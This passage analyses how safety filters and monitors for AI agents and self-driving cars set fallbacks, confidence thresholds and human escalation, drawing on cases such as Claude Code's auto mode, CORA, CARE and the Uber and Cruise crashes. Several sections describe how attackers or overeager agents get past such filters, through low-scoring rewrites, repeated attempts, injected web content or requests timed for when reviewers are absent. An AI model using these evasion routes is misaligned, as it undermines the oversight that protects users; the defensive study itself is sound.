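RouteBR shows the harm denial does when a filter loses a source of facts. The system has to match the customer's words to a registered object before it forwards a request about a fund. Cao and colleagues switched off the matching component and ran 40 test requests, of which RouteBR should have forwarded 22 to a service and held back 18.

| | Legitimate requests blocked | Requests wrongly forwarded | Correct outcomes |
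|---|---|---|---|
| Matching component on | 0 of 22 | 0 of 18 | 100% |
| Matching component off | 22 of 22 | 0 of 18 | 45% |

With the component off, RouteBR never forwarded a request that it should have held back, but it also served none of the customers who needed an object matched. The researchers caused this failure deliberately, so the figures don't measure how often it would happen in practice. In a separate set of 280 requests with everything working, RouteBR wrongly blocked 1 of 114 legitimate requests and wrongly forwarded none of the other 166.

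The table also shows why counting prevented harms is not enough to judge a filter. A filter that blocks everything never allows a forbidden action, but users who cannot get their work done are likely to switch it off.

The form of refusal also matters. RouteBR can ask for clarification, defer the request, hand it to someone else or reject it. In this test, it asked all 22 customers to clarify. Asking is reasonable when a request is ambiguous, but a customer who had already given the fund's exact name would have had nothing to add. If a filter can detect that its matching component has failed, it would do better to hand the request to a member of staff.

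### Two accidents with self-driving cars

An unsent email stays where it is, and a bank can ask a customer to wait. A moving car can't wait, because if its software blocks one action, the car will do something else at speed.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

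Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It also treated objects in the "other" class as stationary. As a result, it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving towards the car's lane. The software did not need to settle on a classification to respond, because a vehicle, a bicycle or an unidentified object moving into the car's path is a good reason to slow down.

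The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding it required an emergency manoeuvre, and this triggered a feature called action suppression. For one second, the car held back hard braking to give the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, or the human operator time to take over. Uber had added the delay because the unfinished software raised false alarms, and braking hard for no reason can cause an accident.

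When the second was over, the software was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking that hard could not prevent it, so the car sounded a warning and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Earlier braking might not have prevented the collision, but the car would have hit her at a lower speed.

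The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing the risks inadequately and supervising its operators poorly. The one-second delay relied on a person being ready to take over, and the company had done too little to ensure that. Uber later removed the delay and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe.

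Action suppression worked like an action filter with a precondition: it blocked hard braking until the software had confirmed the hazard. It was fail-closed by the same definition as the email filter. But with hard braking blocked, the car continued at about 40 miles per hour and covered roughly 18 metres in that one second.

The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 miles per hour, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles order that suspended Cruise's permits. She survived with serious injuries.

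Cruise told the national road safety regulator in its recall notice that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car and tried to get out of the traffic in response. The engineering firm Exponent, in a review for Cruise, found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but did not identify or track them.

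Pulling over is often a sensible response to a minor collision. A car that stops in its lane can cause another crash, and San Francisco's fire department had already complained about driverless cars blocking its crews. Cruise's cars pulled over as a fallback when they could not continue a trip, but this was safe only if the car had correctly identified what it had hit. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision.

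### Choosing the fallback action

In both accidents, the decision that mattered was the choice of fallback action, which the label "fail-closed" does not specify. A filter always selects either the proposed action or a fallback, and a fail-closed filter selects the fallback when it cannot classify the situation. Whether that is cautious depends on the fallback.

The same car can even be fail-closed in opposite ways, depending on which action the filter checks. If the proposed action is "brake hard" and the precondition is that the hazard is real, a filter that cannot classify a person in the road blocks the braking, and the car keeps moving. If the proposed action is "continue in this lane" and the precondition is that the lane is clear, the same uncertainty makes the car brake. "Fail-closed" therefore has a definite meaning only once the designer has specified the fallback.

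| System | What the filter blocks | Fallback action | When the fallback does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Emailing a file | Keep the file | The buyer's deadline passes |
| Hard-fail browser | Opening a site | Show an error | The authority's server is down |
| Uber's test car | Hard braking | Keep driving for a second | The hazard is real |
| Cruise's car | Continuing the trip | Pull over | Someone is under the car |

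Some designs need different fallbacks for different directions of the same action. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which people can leave through but not enter. Locking the door in both directions would keep thieves out more reliably, but it would be deadly in a fire.

A fallback is also an action, so it has preconditions. Pulling over requires a clear path, working steering and nobody under the wheels. Staying still requires much less, though it is a bad choice on a railway crossing. Software that has just failed to classify a situation is likely to be wrong about other facts too, which is a reason to prefer a fallback that depends on as few of them as possible. The designer could also rank several fallbacks and let the car use each one only after confirming its preconditions. The car must be able to use the last one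 without any checks, or the filter could run out of options.

Software agents need the same planning when a task has several steps. Suppose an agent moving a passenger to a later flight cancels the original booking, and then the filter blocks the new one because it cannot determine whether the passenger approved the price. Doing nothing would have been safe before the cancellation, but now it leaves the passenger without a seat. Ending the process, as auto mode does after too many denials when no user is available, would do the same. The airline could avoid this by making the filter check both steps before it allows the first, or by having the agent reserve the new seat before it gives up the old one.

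## Acting on a confidence threshold

A filter that denies every action it cannot classify treats a document with a 1% chance of being confidential the same as one with a 99% chance. If the filter can estimate that chance, it can compare the likely harm of allowing the action with the likely harm of denying it.

### Deriving the thresholds

Let p be the probability that an action is forbidden. A false allowance costs A, a false block costs B, and asking a reviewer costs h, whatever the answer. Assume for now that the reviewer never errs. The expected losses are:

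- **Allow:** pA
- **Deny:** (1 − p)B
- **Ask:** h

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful. Allowing a harmful action causes a loss A, denying a harmless one causes a loss B, and asking a person causes a loss h either way. The expected loss is therefore pA for allowing, (1 − p)B for denying and h for asking, and the filter should choose the option with the smallest. Denying beats allowing when (1 − p)B < pA, which rearranges to p > B/(A + B). Asking beats allowing when p > h/A, and it beats denying when p < 1 − h/B.

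Suppose the loss is 1,000 from leaking a confidential document, 10 from wrongly holding back an email, and 2 from a review. If p is the probability that an email would leak a confidential document, the filter should allow the email when p is below 0.002, ask a reviewer when p is between 0.002 and 0.8, and deny it when p is above 0.8. Without a reviewer, the filter should allow the email when p is below 10/1,010, or about 0.0099, and deny it when p is above that.

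| p | Loss from allowing | Loss from denying | Loss from asking | Best choice | Best choice without a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 9.99 | 2 | Allow | Allow |
| 0.005 | 5 | 9.95 | 2 | Ask | Allow |
| 0.6 | 600 | 4 | 2 | Ask | Deny |
| 0.9 | 900 | 1 | 2 | Deny | Deny |

The unlabelled price list scored 60%, so it should go to the reviewer. If a review cost more than AB/(A + B), which is about 9.90 here, asking the reviewer would not be the best choice at any probability.

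The thresholds change with the losses. If the loss from leaking the price list were only 2, the filter should allow it at 60%, because the cut-off rises to 10/12, or 0.83. If the buyer's deadline raises the loss from a false block to 500, the cut-off without a reviewer becomes one third. The loss from asking can vary too, since interrupting someone is worse at three in the morning than at three in the afternoon. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which this loss differs from case to case.

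The derivation also shows when a fixed default makes sense. If the filter has no specific information about an unlabelled file, the best estimate of p is the share of such files that are confidential. If there is no reviewer and a leak is 100 times as harmful as a false block, failing open does less expected harm when that share is 1 in 200, and failing closed does less when it is 1 in 50. So a leak being much worse than a false block doesn't by itself justify failing closed. The company has to measure the share among files the filter cannot classify, because it could be much higher than among all files if people tend to leave sensitive drafts unlabelled.

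### Chow's reject option

This rule is a form of the "reject option", which C. K. Chow studied in 1957 for machines that recognise printed characters. Such a machine could decline to classify a character it was likely to misread. In 1970, Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes. If either error has a loss of 1 and rejecting has a loss of c, the classifier should reject when p lies between c and 1 − c. This is the email filter's rule with A = B = 1 and h = c.

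The classifier only has to place p on the correct side of each threshold. With c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The email filter can be similarly imprecise above 0.8. At the lower threshold, though, it has to distinguish a 1-in-1,000 chance from a 4-in-1,000 chance, which is much harder.

Chow's analysis assumes that the classifier has the true probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls this impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors and proposed using separate thresholds for different classes.

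### When the scores are wrong

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that about 1 in 1,000 of the documents it scores at 0.001 are confidential. An overconfident classifier gives scores that are closer to 0 or 1 than they should be. Suppose one scores 10,000 emails at 0.001 and another 10,000 at 0.9, but the true shares are 1% and 50%:

| Score | True share forbidden | Verdict | Errors the scores imply | Actual errors |
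|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | Allow | 10 false allowances | 100 false allowances |
| 0.9 | 50% | Deny | 1,000 false blocks | 5,000 false blocks |

For each group, the scores imply a loss of 10,000, which is less than the 20,000 the filter would spend on reviews, so it doesn't request them. The actual losses are 100,000 in the first group and 50,000 in the second. The filter should have requested reviews for all of these emails, but the classifier's overconfidence pushed their scores outside the range that triggers a review.

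The company can correct this by collecting documents whose status it knows and replacing each score with the share of documents with that score that turned out to be confidential. The lower threshold requires a lot of data, because to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of the documents in a group are confidential, the company would have to check about 1,500 of them and find none confidential.

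Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. If 1 in 200 documents is confidential, a classifier that gives every document a score of 0.005 is perfectly calibrated, but it would send them all to the reviewer.

### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can provide a guarantee even when the scores are poorly calibrated. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds one metal bowl and one plastic bowl. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

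1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

KnowNo sets the cut-off using 400 example situations in which the researchers have marked the correct option. For a target of 85%, the basic method chooses a cut-off that the correct option's score reaches in 341 of the 400 examples. If a new situation comes from the same source, its correct option's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 401 scores, so the probability that it reaches the cut-off is at least 341/401, just over 85%. KnowNo adjusts this cut-off so that, with 99% confidence, the same set of examples can be used for many new situations.

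This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. With a worse model, more options pass the threshold, so the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the options labelled D and E, KnowNo still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with their first language model. Across tests in simulation and on real robots, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

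The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the model's input describes the objects correctly, that the person answers faithfully, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed the task only 76% of the time.

### When new cases differ from the examples

The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration examples. If the robot moves from the kitchen to a workshop, a new situation is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank, so the guarantee based on the 341 successes in the kitchen no longer holds. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) found that when the conditions of use differed from those of calibration, coverage calibrated at 90% fell to 74% on average, and much further in one subgroup.

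One partial remedy is to reweight the calibration examples. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. If a banking app accounts for 2% of the calibration examples but 10% of actual use, the method can count each banking example about five times. This corrects for a change in how often people use each app, but it does not help if an update moves the "Transfer" button to where "Cancel" used to be.

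*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which controls risk over the long run without assuming that new cases resemble old ones. The basic idea is to make the system more cautious after losses and less cautious when losses stay below the target. This method suits frequent, small losses that someone notices quickly. It suits leaks of confidential documents less well, because the filter would have to let some documents out before it became stricter, and those leaks might go unnoticed.

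### Choosing which error rate to control

Coverage is a poor target for an action filter. If 1% of proposed actions are forbidden, a filter that labels every action "permitted" is right 99% of the time. It meets a 95% coverage target while allowing every forbidden action.

CORA controls harm more directly. A model called the Guardian gives each proposed action a risk score, and CORA executes the action only if the score is at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, Feng and colleagues take n labelled examples and count the number of harmful ones, k, that each possible threshold would let through. They choose the highest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) stays within the user's limit. With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 9.

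The CORA paper describes a 1% limit as meaning that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. Its formula guarantees less, because it calculates the rate over all proposed actions, including those CORA holds back. Suppose CORA executes 20 of 100 proposed actions and one of the 20 is harmful. It has met the 1% limit, but 5% of the actions it executed were harmful. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead controls the error rate among the answers a system gives, which is closer to what most users would want to know.

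Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks. Its rate of unnecessary intervention was 19.23% on the harmful tasks and 0.42% on the harmless ones. On the harmful tasks, its harm rate was 4.37%, slightly higher than the 3.58% of the AutoGLM agent with no filter. They argue that an agent can achieve a low harm rate by doing very little. CORA did much better on their measure of correct intervention, at 80% compared with 44%. They wrote these tasks separately from the calibration data, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover them.

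An average can also hide failures in the part of an action that matters most. In an email, for example, an outsider who changes the recipient usually does more damage than one who changes a sentence in the body. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a separate threshold for each kind of field, such as recipients, credentials and content. In the paper's data, about 12% of fields specified a target, such as a recipient or an account, so a 1% limit across all fields would allow attackers to corrupt about 8% of targets if every failure occurred in those fields.

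Separate thresholds need more data. With n examples of a field, the smallest limit the method can certify is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99 examples. Rahman and colleagues had 145 to 531 target fields for each language model they tested, but at most 22 credentials, so they had to pool credentials with other high-risk fields. This gives a guarantee for the group but not for credentials alone.

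Stricter control also blocked much more useful work. Without a defence, attackers changed a high-risk field in 39.7% of attacked runs. With separate thresholds, they never succeeded, but the filter interfered with 30.6% of harmless fields. Task success fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the filter rejected suspicious calls, and to 25.2% when it replaced suspicious values with trusted ones. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so the agents could not replan.

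Even separate thresholds control only averages within each group. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies similar methods to groups of language models, says in its ethics statement that its method does not guarantee safety for individual cases or subgroups.

### Auto mode's two classifiers

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, sets its threshold with words instead of a number. A first classifier, instructed to "err on the side of blocking", gives a yes-or-no answer, without reasoning, on whether to block an action. If the answer is yes, a second pass reasons step by step about the same action and makes the final decision.

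The second pass can clear an action that the first one flagged, but it never sees an action that the first one allowed. Adding it can therefore only reduce false blocks and increase false allowances, as Anthropic's results show:

| Test | First classifier alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
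| Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The 17% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 52 such actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic was also measuring its own product, and the harmless actions came from its own employees, whose work may differ from that of other users.

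The second stage prevents false blocks on 8.1% of harmless actions but adds false allowances on about 10.4% of overeager ones. If we use the earlier losses and treat a false allowance as 100 times as bad as a false block, the second stage reduces the total loss only if fewer than about 1 in 130 actions reaching the classifier are overeager. Anthropic doesn't report what share of those actions are overeager.

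The software could also ask the user whenever the two stages disagree. With a review penalty of 2, if more than about 1 in 640 actions were overeager, asking would be better than letting the second stage decide. But it would interrupt the user for about 8% of harmless actions, and Anthropic designed auto mode to avoid interruptions.

A different threshold might not fix many of the remaining errors. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the prompt, but found no change that did more good than harm.

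### ClinGuard's 0.9 cut-off

Wu and colleagues propose ClinGuard, a filter for hospital coordination. When measurements are not enough to tell whether a patient is unstable, a classifier may read the patient's notes and return "stable" or "unstable" with a confidence. If the confidence is below 0.9, ClinGuard changes the label to "unknown". Their sample rule sends unknown cases to the attending doctor.

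This is Chow's rule with c = 0.1. It would minimise the expected loss if both errors were equally bad and each was ten times as bad as asking the doctor. For irreversible or urgent actions, Wu and colleagues expect a cut-off of 0.95 or higher, and 0.95 would correspond to errors 20 times as bad as asking. But wrongly treating an unstable patient as stable could be far worse than the reverse. A hospital could use separate cut-offs, requiring much more confidence for "stable" than for "unstable".

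Applying a threshold to each predicate also ignores how uncertainty accumulates. Suppose a transfer requires five facts, and the classifier is 90% confident of each. ClinGuard would treat all five as established. If the facts are independent, the probability that all five are true is only 59%, and depending on how they are related, it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The ethical governor's τ has the same problem when an attack depends on several uncertain classifications. A better method would estimate the probability that the whole action is forbidden and apply the threshold to that.

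Wu and colleagues describe 0.9 as a starting value for each hospital to adjust. The hospital would first run ClinGuard without letting it act, until there were at least a few hundred cases for each type of task and unit. Clinicians who had not written the rules would then judge a sample that included extra cases near the cut-off. A few hundred cases could be enough to detect a 5% error rate among the "stable" labels, but not to reliably distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.5%.

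There is no evidence yet that the 0.9 threshold works well. ClinGuard approved none of the 674 transactions in a laboratory test, so the test could not measure how often it wrongly approves an action.

### Can an open-textured predicate have a probability?

Some people will object that p makes no sense when a predicate has open texture. The 60% for the price list reflects uncertainty about a fact, but no unknown fact settles whether the half-public draft announcement counts as public, so there is nothing for a probability to estimate.

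One reply is to estimate how competent judges would rule. If six of ten trained employees would call the draft confidential, there is a 60% chance that a randomly chosen one would. The company can test that estimate by asking the employees, and A becomes the loss from sending something the judge would have held back. Wu and colleagues similarly use clinicians' judgments as the standard for calibrating ClinGuard. They also record disagreements as evidence that the rule is underspecified.

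This makes the probability meaningful, but someone still has to choose the judges, and lawyers may call more drafts confidential than salespeople do. If one person at the company has authority over the rule, p should be the probability that this person would rule against the email. A vote among other employees is only indirect evidence of how that person would rule.

The derivation assumes that each question settles a single case, so it undervalues asking what a word means. If the person in charge decides that half-public drafts are confidential, the filter can apply that decision to later drafts. If the company handles 50 such drafts a year, a review cost of 2 comes to only 0.04 per draft, and asking becomes the best choice for any p between 0.00004 and 0.996.

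The reply works less well for cases nobody foresaw. The past rulings used to train a classifier include no examples like the supplier's software agent that runs on the company's own servers. The classifier may still give a confident score, because the agent's address looks like an employee's. The company could ask the judges about that agent, but only after someone noticed it was unusual.

### When an attacker chooses the input

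Calibration describes how often a score is wrong for the documents people normally send. An attacker can look for a confidential document that gets a low score, or rewrite one until it does. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 documents that score 0.001 are confidential, as the score implies. An insider then adds 40 confidential documents, rewritten so that they also score 0.001. The true share rises to about 0.5%, well above the 0.2% at which the filter should ask.

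Repeated attempts make it easier to get past the filter. The full auto mode pipeline missed 5.7% of the synthetic attempts at data theft. If each attempt had that chance independently, an attacker would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 69% of the time. An attacker who repeated the same attempt would probably succeed less often, while one who learned from each refusal could succeed more often.

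Rahman and colleagues tested defences against attackers who used kinds of attack absent from the calibration data and chose the least detectable of several working prompts. A defence with one fixed threshold let through violations in 3.6% to 6.5% of target fields, above its 2% limit, while their defence with separate thresholds let through none.

In another test, the attacker's text no longer appeared word for word in the material the agent read, which made it harder to detect. With the fixed threshold, the violation rate averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the separate thresholds on examples of this attack reduced violations to 0.04%, but the filter then interfered with 84% of harmless fields because its scores barely distinguished them from corrupted ones. Recalibration also requires labelled examples of the attack, so it cannot help against one that nobody has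 identified yet.

Designers can limit how much an attacker influences the score. CORA fixes the user's goal at the start and treats any text on the screen as evidence instead of instructions. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. A malicious web page therefore cannot address the classifier directly, and the agent cannot argue that an action is safe. But the classifier also loses useful evidence. If an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the job's identifier in a search result or made it up.

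## Seeking more evidence or a human decision

A filter that gives the unlabelled price list a 60% chance of being confidential can look for the missing fact, or hold the email and ask someone, instead of acting on that estimate. Looking usually takes much less time and effort than asking, so it makes sense to do that first.

### Evidence the filter can collect itself

The loss calculation treats a reliable automatic check as a reviewer who never errs and adds almost no loss. Suppose a database lookup adds a loss of 0.01, compared with 2 for a human review, while a leak still adds 1,000 and a false block 10. The lookup is worth making whenever the probability that the email is forbidden is between 0.00001 and 0.999. The filter can skip the lookup only when the result couldn't change the verdict, as with the label on a file addressed to a colleague.

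Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two such checks. One applies to commands that can discard a programmer's work, such as `git reset --hard`. In the version-control program Git, this command throws away any changes that the programmer has not yet saved to the project's history. It can destroy a day's work, but it is harmless if there are no such changes. Auto mode now gives its classifier the repository's current status before a command of this kind runs, so the classifier can take into account what would be lost.

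Auto mode also checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination. Sending code to the team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may be a leak, and the command can look much the same in both cases.

These checks answer only part of the question. A status report shows that there is unsaved work but not whether the programmer wants to keep it.

Some evidence suggests extra context helps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and its data-handling rules, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic added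 facts and rules together, so these figures don't show how much the facts contributed.

There are other facts that a quick check cannot reveal. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download tool is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. Neither the command's wording nor the repository's status would reveal this.

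Facts can also change between the check and the action. If the office assistant edits a file after the filter reads its label, the label may no longer describe the file it sends. The assistant could avoid this by sending the exact copy that the filter examined.

### A second opinion from a model

If the evidence still doesn't settle a case, a designer can send it to a second automated reviewer before asking a person. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that does this for shell commands, the text instructions an agent uses to operate a computer. Fixed rules score each command by what it does, which files it touches, how it is built and whether it matches a known attack pattern. The filter allows commands that score below 0.15, denies those that score 0.35 or more, and issues a warning for those in between.

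Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. It gave warnings for 117. For 94 of these, a single piece of evidence, such as an attempt to read a secret key, was enough to justify a denial, so fixed rules kept them denied. A language model, told to deny when unsure, reviewed the other 23. It denied 20 and allowed 3, all harmless commands that copied files to another machine.

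The model therefore halved the number of safe commands that CARE blocked, from 6 to 3, without releasing a dangerous one. The difference is only three commands and could easily be due to chance. The larger problem was that CARE let through 53 of the 220 dangerous commands. These scored below 0.15, so the model never reviewed them and couldn't correct the errors.

The model also received little new information. Its input included the command, the score and a list of the rules that had fired, but not the user's request or the conversation. One of the commands it released copied a folder to a machine called "gpu01". This could be a routine transfer or a theft, depending on who controls gpu01, which neither the rules nor the model could check.

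This weakness matters more when the commands come from an attacker. Liu and colleagues had another copy of the same model write 600 commands in response to malicious requests, then ran them in an isolated test system:

| Filter | Harmful commands that ran successfully |
|---|---|
| None | 449 of 600 (74.8%) |
| Fixed rules, blocking every warning | 224 of 600 (37.3%) |
| Fixed rules plus the model | 315 of 600 (52.5%) |

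By these figures, the model released 92 commands that the rules had stopped, and 91 of them achieved the attacker's goal. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model was lenient because the attacker was the same model and shared its style. A different model might do better, but they didn't test one in this role.

The fixed rules limited the damage such a reviewer could do. When Liu and colleagues switched off the rule that protects sensitive files in the main test, 88 commands went to the model instead of 23, and the number of dangerous commands CARE caught fell from 167 to 154. So escalation is useful only when the reviewer knows something the filter doesn't, and for many open questions that means a person.

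### What happens to an escalated email

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) follows an escalation through an email agent much like the office assistant. One of its sample policies requires approval for any outside recipient who is not on a trusted list. In the sample log, the agent drafts an email, and the system identifies the person who started the task as the reviewer, creates an approval request and waits. The reviewer asks for a different event date instead of approving or refusing, and the agent writes a new draft. The example is an illustration, not a test. A revised draft is a new action, so the filter has to check it again.

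The information shown to a reviewer affects how useful the answer is. For the price list, "Allow this email?" invites a quick yes. It would be better to tell the owner that the list has no label, that the recipient works for another firm, and that the email is permissible only if the list is not confidential, and then ask whether the list is confidential. The owner would know this, and the filter can store the answer as a label so that nobody has to ask again.

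The request should show the file name and recipient from the filter's own records and clearly label any explanation from the assistant. The approval should cover only that file and recipient. Otherwise the assistant could get permission for one email and send another.

Escalating to a human works only if somebody answers in time. If the buyer needs the list by noon and the owner is on a plane until three, the filter must decide at noon without an answer. Escalation has then only postponed the choice between failing open and failing closed, so a design that escalates needs a second default for unanswered requests. Cheng and colleagues' sample policies specify who must approve what, but not how long to wait or what to do when nobody replies.

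The earlier losses give a rule for choosing this second default. Let r be the probability that the owner answers in time, and suppose that the request costs 2 whether or not the owner answers. At p = 0.6, denying the email immediately costs 4. The alternatives are:

- **Ask, and deny if nobody answers:** 2 + (1 − r) × 4, which is less than 4 if r is above 50%.
- **Ask, and allow if nobody answers:** 2 + (1 − r) × 600, which is less than 4 only if r is above 99.7%.

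Asking the owner is reasonable if they are more likely than not to answer and the filter blocks the action when they don't. For an email with p = 0.005, however, sending it after the deadline does less expected harm than blocking it. In general, if the reviewer doesn't answer, the filter should do whatever it would have done without one.

An attacker can undermine this reasoning by choosing when to make a request. An insider who knows that unanswered requests go through will send the price list at three in the morning, or send the owner many other requests first. Treating silence as refusal is safer for anything an attacker might want, even when p is low.

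The filter also needs a rule for late answers. If the owner approves at three, after the deadline, the buyer may have withdrawn or the prices may have changed. The filter could let approvals expire, or it could check the facts again before acting on an old one.

### How often do people catch a dangerous command?

So far the calculation has assumed that the reviewer never makes mistakes. Anthropic tested that assumption by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Claude Code asked them to approve commands as they worked. Once per session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

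Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed level.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. If a company had used auto mode first and then asked the testers to review the commands it allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

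There are several reasons not to generalise from these results. Anthropic was studying its own product and cited the results as a reason for making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs, and people may check more carefully when their own files are at risk. Each tester met a single planted command, so the study recorded one decision per person. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have differed from those who met the command early, for example by clicking faster throughout.

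A catch rate alone does not show that auto mode is the better judge, because it does not count false blocks. Willison finds it believable that auto mode works better than constantly asking for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

Data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose which mode to work in and a language model graded the harm.

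### Asking a reviewer who makes mistakes

Suppose a reviewer catches a share c of forbidden actions and approves every permitted one. With probability p the email is forbidden, and with probability 1 − c the reviewer misses it, so the expected loss from asking rises from h to:

h + p(1 − c)A

Asking beats allowing if this is less than pA, which gives p > h/(cA). It beats denying if it is less than (1 − p)B, which gives p < (B − h)/(B + (1 − c)A). There is a range of p that satisfies both only if:

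c > h/A + h/B

With A = 1,000, B = 10 and h = 2, the right-hand side is 0.002 + 0.2, or about 0.20. A reviewer who catches less than a fifth of forbidden emails is never worth asking, whatever the filter's estimate. The range narrows quickly even for reviewers who are far better than that:

| Forbidden emails the reviewer catches | Ask when p is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.002 and 0.8 |
| 99% | 0.002 and 0.4 |
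| 90% | 0.002 and 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.004 and 0.016 |
| 25% | 0.008 and 0.011 |
| 13.6% | Never |

Almost all of the change is at the upper end. When an email is probably forbidden, refusing it is unlikely to cause any loss, while each missed leak causes a loss of 1,000.

This changes the earlier conclusion about the price list. A 60% score meant that the filter should ask a perfect reviewer, but asking a fallible one is better than denying only if that reviewer catches more than 99.7% of confidential files. The list's owner may well meet that standard, because they either know whether it's confidential or have the authority to decide. A busy colleague on duty probably doesn't, so the filter should deny if it can't reach the owner.

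The testers' 13.6% is below the minimum of 20%, and so is the 17% from early in their sessions. Asking people may still be worthwhile, because the minimum depends on the losses. If the loss from a review were 1 instead of 2, a catch rate of 13.6% would leave a narrow range of p, from about 0.007 to 0.010, in which asking was best. The testers' task also differed from answering an undecided filter's questions, because they were approving a stream of mostly routine commands with nothing to show that one of them was different. However, the calculation slightly overstates the benefit of asking, since real reviewers sometimes refuse permitted emails too.

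### Fewer and better questions

The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that a question can do harm beyond taking up the reviewer's time. If each request makes the reviewer a little less attentive to the next one, h understates the loss from asking, and a filter that escalates every small doubt will make the reviewer less attentive to the large ones. Looking up labels automatically, storing answers and raising the lower threshold would all reduce the number of questions people have to answer.

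Asking fewer questions might not be enough. Even the testers who had seen few requests missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so the way a request presents the action probably matters too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run single commands but 39% of plans for whole tasks. Plans come up less often, and they describe something the user has an opinion about.

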